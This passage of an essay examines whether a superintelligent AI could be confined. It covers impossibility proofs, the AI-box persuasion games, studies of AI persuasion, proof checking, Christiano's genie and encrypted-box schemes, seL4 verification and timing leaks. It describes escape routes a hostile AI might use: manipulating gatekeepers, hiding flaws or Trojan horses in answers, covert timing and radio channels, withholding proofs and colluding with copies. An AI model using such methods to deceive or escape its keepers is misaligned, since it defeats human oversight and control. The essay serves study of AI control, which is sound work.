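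Another of the paper's examples shows that a problem can be unsolvable in general even though particular cases can be solved. A busy beaver is a simple machine that, among all machines with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2021, the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another could beat it, because about 40 others had resisted analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine could. Settling the five-state case took decades of effort, however, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to analyze a superintelligence.

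### Finite computers and machines that must stop

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory can be in only 2^M different states. If it receives no new input, it must eventually either stop or return to a state it has already been in, after which it will repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker can therefore always find out whether it stops.

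In practice this rarely helps. Melo and colleagues suggest that 2^80 states might be a manageable number. A checker that examined a billion billion states a second would need two weeks to get through 2^80 states and about 40,000 years to get through 2^100. They also point out that the checker has to be much larger than the computer it checks, and that the checker itself then has to be checked.

Melo and colleagues propose building machines that are certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, and a language model stops if its operators limit the length of its answers. The guarantee disappears when the model runs in a loop as an agent, unless a counter also limits the loop. Once the machine is certain to produce an output, a separate program, the judge, can examine the output and replace it with a harmless dummy answer if necessary. They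 also describe starting from a few components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields an unlimited number of provably aligned machines, although most conceivable machines are not among them.

They acknowledge the difficulties. Dummy answers make the system less accurate, and a machine that always stops is easier to check but no better behaved. The main problem is writing a judge that can recognize a bad answer. Nobody knows how to do that when the answer is a drug that does harm ten years later.

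Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains even if machines are finite. He agrees that keepers could check any single fixed machine by exhaustive search, but the search may take impossibly long, and no algorithm can certify a property for all possible finite machines. He thinks people need that wider guarantee because a machine that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. He proves that no general method can tell in advance whether a safe machine will still be safe after its next rewrite. He also argues that a second machine can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would be one itself and would need its own supervisor.

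These are good reasons not to let a machine rewrite itself freely, but weaker reasons to give up on a box, since the keepers can forbid rewriting or refuse to run a new version until they have checked it. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a machine whose behavior has stopped changing is no longer general, and he counts boxing among the measures that sacrifice something for safety. His answer depends partly on how he defines "general". A machine that no longer changed but could design drugs, bridges and power stations would be "narrow" in his sense, and most people would still want it.

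### Does "undecidable" mean "unsafe"?

Several recent papers claim more than the mathematics supports. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove mathematically, from the halting problem, that misalignment is inevitable. Undecidability doesn't imply this, because there may be many safe machines even if no algorithm can identify them all. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly says that his theorem does not show that self-modifying machines are unsafe.

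Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend keeping a variety of differently motivated machines that hold one another in check, much as Drexler did in 1986. To explore this, they ran ten ethical debates among language models, with a person or some of the models arguing contrary positions. Across 1,029 comments, opinions shifted much more among the openly available models than among the proprietary ones. The debates show which models are easier to sway, but they are not evidence for the proof and only slightly support the idea that variety prevents disasters.

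*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, makes an even stronger claim. It opens with the promise of a "Proof of Logical Impossibility" and lists five barriers, with nicknames such as "Can't Find It" and "Can't Check It". At least one of the five applies only to systems that satisfy special axioms.

Großmann (2026) takes a more qualified position than the title *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* suggests. He reports that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. He grants that such results describe the worst case and that many restricted systems may be easy to verify. He also accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

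But worst cases matter more for a confined superintelligence than for ordinary software, because a machine that wanted to get something past its keepers might look for one, while a programmer who wants colleagues to understand a program will avoid them. Großmann cites a proof that someone could construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The keepers can again refuse whatever they can't analyze. A hostile machine could then make itself useless, but it couldn't escape this way.

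### Yampolskiy's wider thesis

In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Roman Yampolskiy argues that an advanced machine's reasons would often be too complicated for people, so any explanation they could follow would leave something out. He also argues that people could not predict exactly what the machine would do, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as the machine. It is hard to see how people could fully control something they could neither understand nor predict.

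But control may not require such detailed predictions. A beginner can't foresee the moves of a strong chess program, yet can be confident that it will make only legal ones, because the software that runs the game rejects all others. A machine's keepers need to make this kind of prediction about what it can send out of its box, though the answers they permit may still be harmful.

*On Controllability of AI* gives the fullest treatment of the thesis that control cannot be guaranteed. Yampolskiy accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He borrows a distinction between two uses of "impossible" from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One means that impossibility can be proved, given certain axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to show that control is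 impossible in the first sense.

His formal argument relies on limits to verification like Rice's theorem, so it too shows only that no method can verify every machine, not that a particular machine can't be verified. He also quotes another writer's short "theorem" that nobody can solve the control problem globally, because even if one machine is provably safe, somebody else can alter a copy or build a different machine without the safeguards. This is a fair warning about what other people might do, but the provably safe machine would still be under control.

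Yampolskiy also makes a conceptual argument that people can have control or safety but not both. His example is a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" A car that follows the order literally would stop in the middle of the highway. One with some common sense would pull onto the shoulder, and one that infers the passenger needs a restroom would drive to the next rest stop. A car that acts on its own judgment of what is best for the passenger would drive to the gym without being asked. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the less control the passenger has. But the car that drives to the rest stop is a counterexample if it still obeys when the passenger says "No, here". People who can overrule a machine have most of the control they want, although they may not know when to overrule it.

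The rest of his case is inductive. AI systems have failed repeatedly as they have become more capable, nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, and many writers doubt that anyone can. He thinks the burden of proof lies with the optimists, since computer scientists normally make sure that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He admits that neither side has been very rigorous. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes at length, objects that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Paul Christiano, whom he also quotes, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is. Past failures are good evidence that the next method will have flaws too, but poor evidence about all possible methods.

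Yampolskiy's conclusion is also milder than the word "uncontrollable" suggests. In the abstract of the journal version (Yampolskiy 2022), he claims that people cannot "fully" control advanced AI. He expects that they can achieve "Safer AI", but thinks this is not enough when human survival is at stake, because partial safety does not exist in that case.

Großmann is right that rare failures add up, but how fast they add up depends heavily on the size of the risk, which has to be measured. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that a harm-checker's error rate might be arbitrarily small, though never zero. Suppose a checker examines a million designs a year and one mistake would be fatal. If it makes a mistake once in a million designs, the chance of disaster within a year is about 63%. If it makes one in a trillion, the chance is one in a million, which is smaller than many risks people already accept.

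Yampolskiy's earlier work is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that partial safety is worthless. The confinement protocol he proposed in *Leakproofing the singularity* was meant to delay harm while people benefited from the machine, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote his advice from that paper never to let the machine out "regardless of circumstances". He did not promise that the box would hold forever, so he hasn't contradicted himself. But a delay is most valuable to people who can use it to find a permanent solution, and he later argued that there isn't one. People could still use the time to decide against building anything more powerful.

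### Three meanings of "impossible"

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

| Claim | Standing | Consequence for keepers |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can correctly sort all possible machines into safe and harmful | Proved | They need a cautious checker, and will refuse some safe things |
| Nobody can control any particular superintelligence | Unproved | They should not build one |
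| Control is possible but costs more than people will pay | Varies with the machine, the task and the competition | They could keep control, but may give it up |

The theorems about halting show only that no general guarantee exists. An argument that nobody could control a particular superintelligence would have to rest on facts about that machine and its surroundings, such as how it works, what it knows and which channels it can use.

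Mathematical proofs can also address how much effort alignment takes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that people and machines need a minimum amount of communication to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. With enough participants or objectives, no amount of computing power removes this burden. But the paper also gives algorithms that reach agreement, and it recommends reducing the communication needed by choosing fewer objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

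Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" belongs with the claims about its practical drawbacks. He did not offer a theorem about all possible machines, and his analogy of a prisoner confined to a house applies only if the prisoner's masters act on the prisoner's advice.

The halting theorem supports Vinge's objection in one respect. If someone could write Harm, a program that always correctly decides whether advice is harmful, the masters could run every piece of advice through it and safely follow whatever passed. That would fully answer Vinge's argument about the prisoner locked in a house. Because the theorem rules out such a program, the masters must use a checker that sometimes rejects good advice, and rely on their own judgment about the advice it rejects.

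## Whether people can examine the answers safely

No program can screen every answer correctly, so people will have to judge some of a superintelligence's answers themselves. The proposal that Vinge attributed to Drexler assumes they can do this safely. But Vinge expected the machine to escape through the advice they were examining.

An answer might persuade the gatekeeper to release the machine. It might also seem sound and cause harm only when people use it. The best-known experiments concern persuasion, but even a gatekeeper immune to persuasion might install a program with a hidden flaw.

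### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers. They said nothing it typed could make them release it, because they could always say no. He replied that a machine far more intelligent than humans would make them want to release it, and offered to demonstrate this. He would play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and Yudkowsky would pay the doubter if the doubter didn't let him out.

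Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. Both let him out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reported three more games for larger stakes, of which he won one and lost two. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

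Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Neither player may reveal their conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who knew which argument had worked would tell themselves it would not have worked on them.

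Three wins in five games are too few to show how often this would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated a box and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. Their confidence makes his wins more impressive, but they also took arguments about AI seriously, and a guard with no interest in the subject might have been harder to persuade. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell whether he used an argument that a real machine could use or one that works only in a game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

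Other people have repeated the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two wins as the AI. He complains that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, and his own rules forbid this. Not reading the messages would be an excellent defense against a real machine, but the gatekeeper would get no use out of it. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper lost to someone they live with, and a real machine would probably know its gatekeeper less well. The two players also did not announce the game publicly beforehand. Without such announcements it is hard to know how many games go unreported, and a gatekeeper who said no for two hours has less reason to write about it.

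The rules let the AI player claim some results that a real machine would have to produce. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can type "here's a cure" and both sides have to treat it as real. If the gatekeeper tests the cure, the AI player also makes up the test results. On the other hand, the player is only a human being, and can't show the gatekeeper a real cure or a real dying patient. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

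The games also don't count the escape that Vinge described, in which the prisoner gets out without anyone deciding to release it. If the gatekeeper accepts plans for a molecular factory that a real AI could obviously use to free itself, the AI has still not won under Yudkowsky's rules. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a judge decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan horse, but said he did not have time to run it.

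The games show that one person, typing for a few hours, can sometimes change the mind of somebody who was certain that this was impossible. "I can always just say no" is therefore a poor security plan. Yudkowsky drew a much larger conclusion, that the amount of security people put on the box made no difference because "Humans are not secure", and that safety therefore has to depend on the machine's goals.

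That goes further than the games can support, because in them one person has both the authority and the means to open the box. Keepers could require three people to agree before opening it. If each had a 60% chance of giving in, and they decided independently, all three would give in about 22% of the time. Their decisions might well not be independent, since an argument that works on one gatekeeper may work on the next, but a machine that has to persuade several people has a harder task than Yudkowsky had.

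### How well present systems persuade

Researchers now have much better measurements of persuasion by real AI systems, though in a gentler setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the shift each group of human persuaders achieved beyond that of the control group.

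| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching helped them a little, if at all. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

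In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, compared with the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up"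 was 0.05.

This is a problem for Drexler's hope that a technical AI, which knows engineering but not people, would be safe to talk to. Such a system could produce forty facts in favor of its bridge design without knowing any psychology. If large numbers of facts persuade people, the system's ignorance of psychology protects them less than Drexler supposed.

### What the measurements mean for a gatekeeper

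Unlike a gatekeeper, these participants had no reason to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and nothing bad would happen if they changed their minds. A shift of 13 points on a question of British policy is also very different from breaking a firm rule that one has sworn to keep. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how often a forewarned gatekeeper would give in.

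The persuasion studies offer only hints about whether forewarning would help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. This is weak evidence that warning gatekeepers might not protect them, since a label is a much weaker warning than "this machine may be trying to escape". The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Gatekeepers would presumably know their subject, but they would consult a superintelligence mostly on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

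The results are more useful for designing the channel. The slowed-down AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one. Shortening the output took away its advantage over skilled humans, but it still moved opinions by nearly ten points. Vinge's prisoner, with 600 words every few minutes, could have written more than the slowed-down AI.

Waiting might help more. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had become undetectable. Gatekeepers who pause the machine and forbid any decision for six months could let most of such an effect wear off. But the study gave these participants no further contact with the AI in the meantime, and a gatekeeper who returns with another question is exposed to the machine's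 influence again.

All of this concerns commercial models available between October 2025 and May 2026. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence would exceed them. There may be a limit to how much any text can sway a careful reader, but nobody has found it, and a gatekeeper would be unwise to rely on it.

### Answers that nobody has to read

For some kinds of answer, keepers can avoid persuasion altogether by having a simple program check the answer for them. Formal proofs are the best case. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that they expect a colleague to fill in. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author has to supply every step, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Because the kernel only applies these rules, a machine could not use its knowledge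 of human weaknesses to influence the check.

Without such a check, people depend on experts. When OpenAI released an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it said that their correctness "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

By autumn there were far too many proofs for that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and roughly 42% of the main results came with a formal version in Lean, while the rest had only written arguments.

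Readers found mistakes almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others. The seventeen manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722, which is best read as a lower limit because it counts only mistakes that people had noticed and the company had acted on.

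Little had changed by the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results that nobody had checked in Lean, which were the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some manuscripts so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

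No evidence suggests that the model made the sign error on purpose, but gatekeepers would face a similar problem with a machine that planted errors deliberately. They would find some flaws within a day but would not know how many remained, and each new result built on a flawed one would spread the flaw further.

### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof establishes exactly the statement that somebody typed in, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose people want a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but their formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus another odd number, as 100 is 1 plus 99. Lean would accept the proof, and the proof would be correct, but it would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

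Real mistakes are more subtle. If a Lean author uses the number type that contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, then 2 minus 3 equals 0, so a formula with subtraction can mean something the author didn't intend. A person therefore has to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and the keepers can write them before consulting the machine, so that it can't choose a convenient wording.

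A second gap can open between the formal proof and the explanation that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It consisted of a written paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation (2026)* finds that the Lean code often places stronger conditions than the paper does on how fast certain functions can change, so the code does not confirm those results as the paper states them.

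The mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the proof, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

With a hostile machine, the mismatch would matter much more. The written paper is a long text that would reach human readers with a certificate that doesn't apply to it, and they might be less wary because "the computer checked it". To get the kernel's protection, the keepers have to ignore the machine's explanation and use only the statement they wrote themselves. They would then know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Many mathematicians would find that unsatisfactory, and they are already complaining that AI companies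 send them papers they can barely follow.

OpenAI's most recent large claim shows how quickly checking a machine's answer comes back to people reading it. In October 2026 the company said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. They want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. They are worried about mistakes, not an escape, but five people working through a thousand pages of a machine's reasoning is close to the arrangement Vinge thought would fail.

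### Getting proofs from a machine that hates you

A machine can also do harm with a valid proof. Most theorems have many proofs, so a machine that wanted to manipulate its keepers could pick one whose symbols also spell out a threat. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano tried to remove that choice.

He imagined a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy humanity but wants even more to be free in some other world, where it can harm nobody. A filter checks whatever the genie writes and tells the bottle's owner only "yes, this is a valid proof" or "no". The owner frees the genie after a yes, destroys it after a no, and can conjure up as many new ones as necessary. The genie can't get a yes without producing a real proof. The filter also waits a fixed time before it reports, so the genie can't send a message by answering early or late.

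An owner who knows only that a proof exists can recover the proof itself by asking many genies narrower questions. Suppose that exactly three strings of four binary digits are valid proofs: 0110, 1010 and 1011. The owner asks one genie for a proof that begins with 0, and it succeeds. A second genie fails to find one that begins with 00, so the proof must begin with 01. A third fails with 010, which leaves 011, and a fourth succeeds with 0110. The owner now has the first valid proof in numerical order, and no genie picked it. Two of the four genies died because the owner gave them an impossible task, which Christiano's scheme accepts as a routine loss.

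For long proofs this takes about two questions per digit. Christiano described a faster version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. In its last step, however, one whole message has to pass the filter, after random restrictions have ruled out all the others. This method would give the oracle's keepers a proof that nobody had thought of, whereas an oracle that picks from a list can give only answers they have already written.

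The weakness is that a genie can falsely answer no by withholding a proof. If the genies want the owner to read 1011, the first withholds 0110 and the last withholds 1010. The two in between answer honestly, and the owner reads 1011. The two genies that withhold proofs lose their lives, and Christiano thought that none would make this sacrifice, since each wants its own freedom more than anything else.

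Christiano's readers objected that genies in the same position could predict one another's choices and cooperate without communicating, as Drexler's checkers might. A genie that escaped could then give each of the others a little of what it wanted, such as a few paperclips or spoons. Christiano replied that this arrangement fails if a genie cares only about something that happens before any escape, such as whether its keepers press a reward button before a punishment button. Another objection was that people would first have to build a machine with exactly that goal and make sure the goal survived while the machine improved itself, which would already solve much of the problem that the box was for.

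Christiano later added a note to the post saying that "This scheme doesn't work at all." He had never recommended boxing, and thought it was worth studying mainly because people might not be able to choose when they need it.

One part of the scheme seems to work. If keepers only want to know whether a theorem is true, they can have the checker verify the proof, record the yes, and delete the proof unread. They can trust a yes whatever the machine's goals are, provided that the checker works, but they learn very little from a no because the machine may have withheld a proof.

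Readers of the post also argued about that proviso. One claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes every useful checker hackable, but this confuses checking a proof, which is simple and mechanical, with finding one. Ordinary programming errors are a better objection. A commenter estimated that very good code has about one error in 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 5,000-line checker has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. Most such errors would never let a false proof through, but a superintelligence could search for one that did. Using two checkers written by different people would make this considerably harder.

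### Programs, drugs and plans

Most of what people want from a superintelligence is not a theorem, and the share of the work a checker can do falls quickly as answers become less like theorems.

| Answer | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| A program that comes with a proof | Whether it meets its specification | Whether the specification rules out every harm |
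| A molecule for a drug | Whether it satisfies known chemical rules | What it does to patients, perhaps for decades |
| A plan for a government | Its arithmetic | Nearly everything |

The bookkeeping program that Vinge's prisoner might write for his masters is an intermediate case. They could demand a proof that the program always computes the right balance and never opens a network connection. The proof would be useful, but it would not rule out a message hidden in how long the program takes to run, unless the specification also covered running time.

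Reading the program's code would not settle the matter either. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains why. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that the computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly alters two programs. When it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a hidden way in. When it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds the code that makes both alterations. Somebody can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and the translated compiler will still add it to each new version. An inspector who reads every line of source will therefore find nothing wrong.

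The people confining a superintelligence therefore have to keep their checking tools, and the compilers used to build them, beyond the machine's reach. Tools that existed before the machine are a good choice. This will get harder to arrange if people let AI systems write more and more of their software, since a checker that the machine has changed is no longer independent of it.

A drug cannot be checked against a formal specification, because nobody can write one that covers everything "harmless to patients" requires. Trials help, as do checks by other machines, but neither would reliably catch a delayed harm designed by a far better chemist.

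A plan to reform a country's economy can't go through a proper trial. The government would have to decide based largely on the machine's argument that the plan will work, and that argument would be the kind of fluent, fact-filled text that changed the most opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

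## Whether the enclosure can be sealed

Even if the gatekeepers resist every argument and never install anything they can't check, the machine might still get out through a flaw in the software, hardware or data links around it. In 1973 Lampson doubted that anyone could reliably find every leak. Since then, computer scientists have proved that one small system is free of a class of leaks, but the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

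### What the seL4 proofs establish

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among other programs. A confined program that takes over the kernel controls the computer, so the kernel is a natural place to start building a strong sandbox. seL4 is a very small kernel. The version its developers used for their information-flow proof has about 9,000 lines of C code.

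According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the proofs show that the code meets its specification, down to the instructions the processor executes. They also show that the kernel can enforce integrity (programs can't alter data without permission), confidentiality (they can't learn data without permission) and availability (they can't deprive other programs of resources).

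Confidentiality matters most for a box. The keepers divide the computer into partitions and write a policy listing which partitions may send information to which. Suppose the machine runs in partition A, a filter for its answers runs in B, and the network software runs in C. The policy lets A send to B and B send to C, but not A send directly to C. The proved property, called nonleakage, concerns two runs of the same system. Roughly, if the starting states look the same to C and to every partition whose information could reach C during the run, then C will also look the same at the end of both runs. The machine can therefore influence the network software only through the filter, so the keepers know which program to scrutinize.

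*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that this proof took 27,756 lines and roughly 51 person-months. At the same rate per line of code, a system with a million lines would take one person nearly 500 years. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs might greatly shorten that time.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about what could still go wrong.

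| What the proofs assume | What people still have to check |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm processors |
| The computer starts up properly | About 1,200 lines of code |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | The chips and their operating conditions |
| Devices that access memory directly do not misbehave | Those devices and their drivers |
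| The model of the hardware includes every channel | The developers know that it doesn't |

This is a big improvement for an ordinary server, because people have to check a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code. The list is longer for a confined AI. Large models run on graphics processors, which access memory directly, so the keepers would have to make sure that this complicated hardware and its drivers could not overwrite the kernel. The seL4 project also notes that not every property is available on every platform.

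Another gap lies between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the proofs don't yet cover everything a programmer would expect from the seL4 manual. A programmer building the answer filter might therefore rely on behavior that the manual describes but nobody has proved.

### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality proof covers messages that a program leaves in the kernel's memory, but not messages that it sends by changing how fast another program runs. Processors have caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. If one program fills a cache, the next program runs more slowly because its own data is no longer there, even though the two share no memory that either can read.

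Sison describes two remedies. The kernel can give each program its own part of the cache, or it can clear the cache between programs and then wait. The wait is necessary because clearing a full cache takes longer than clearing an empty one. If clearing takes between 5 and 20 microseconds, the kernel always waits until 20 have passed, just as Lampson's job always takes exactly an hour. The next program's start time then carries no information about how full the cache was.

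Both remedies require hardware support. The x86 and Arm chips that seL4 researchers tested had no instructions for clearing many of the relevant components, and some timing channels were impossible to close. A research platform based on RISC-V, an open processor design, now has the missing features. The researchers are still working on the proof that seL4 closes these channels on such hardware.

How much this matters depends on what the machine would send. Suppose it can leak 1,000 bits a second through timing. A 600-word message, at eight bits per character, would take about half a minute. If the machine's program filled a terabyte, sending a copy would take about 250 years. Something outside also has to receive and decode the signal. A machine alone on its own computer has no such receiver nearby, but one that shares a computer with other programs, or with copies of itself, might.

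### Running the machine on encrypted data

In the same month as his scheme with the genies, Paul Christiano proposed a box that would deal with timing, heat and radiation all at once. His *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes running the machine under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without revealing the data.

A simple version works for addition. Suppose someone wants a helper to add 30 and 45 without learning either number. She adds a secret number to each, 85 to the first and 62 to the second, and keeps only the last two digits, so the helper receives 15 and 07. The helper adds them and returns 22. She subtracts both secret numbers to get −125, then adds 100 until the result is no longer negative, which gives 75. Fully homomorphic encryption does the same for any calculation, including running a program. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry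 showed how to do it, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Christiano's procedure has five steps:

1. The owners encrypt the machine's code and all the data it will need, and keep the secret key well away from it.
2. They run the encrypted machine, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. They destroy the machine.
4. They test the answer while it is still encrypted, and decrypt only one bit, which tells them whether it passed.
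5. If it passed, they decrypt the result they wanted. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

If the machine could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could use that effect to distinguish the encrypted machine from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is sound, the machine has no detectable effect, whatever it computes. The same holds for the computer's heat and radio emissions, which nobody can interpret without the key.

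Encryption would make the machine much slower. Christiano called the methods of 2010 "very inefficient", though he expected them to improve over the following years and decades. If encryption slowed the machine down a million times, the prisoner in Vinge's argument would think no faster than its keepers. The keepers also couldn't watch the machine at work, because they would have to decrypt its reasoning to read it, and that would open a channel.

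In the discussion that followed, Christiano said the weak point was the test of the answer, not the quarantine. He had originally wanted the machine to design a "certifiably friendly" AI, which requires a program that can recognize one. A commenter thought people were very unlikely to be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that the machine could supply a proof for a program to check, but granted that defining "friendly" in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem. The scheme looks much better for a question with only one verifiable answer, because the machine then can't choose among several.

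The secret key is another weakness, because even if the encryption is mathematically secure, it has to run on a physical device. Calculations that use the key give off some radiation, and Christiano thought that a sufficiently powerful machine with enough sensor data might recover the key. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer, or even destroying the key and using a new cryptographic method to reveal the final message.

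### The evolved radio

An experiment with ten transistors shows how easily people can overlook a physical channel. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Layzell connected the transistors through a grid of programmable switches. A computer tested different wirings on the real hardware, scored them, and combined the best ones to make the next generation.

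The target was a signal of 25,000 cycles a second, produced without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Oscillation was so unlikely to appear by chance that Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators, all within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The search that produced these circuits had no intelligence with which to plan a radio, and it had not been set up to produce one.

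Some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When Layzell simulated the oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects he expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment that they think are relevant. Proofs about computers have the same limitation. The seL4 proof is correct about the channels in its model, but the model omits timing. A model that included timing would still omit radio waves and temperature. seL4's developers acknowledge that such proofs "can never be absolute".

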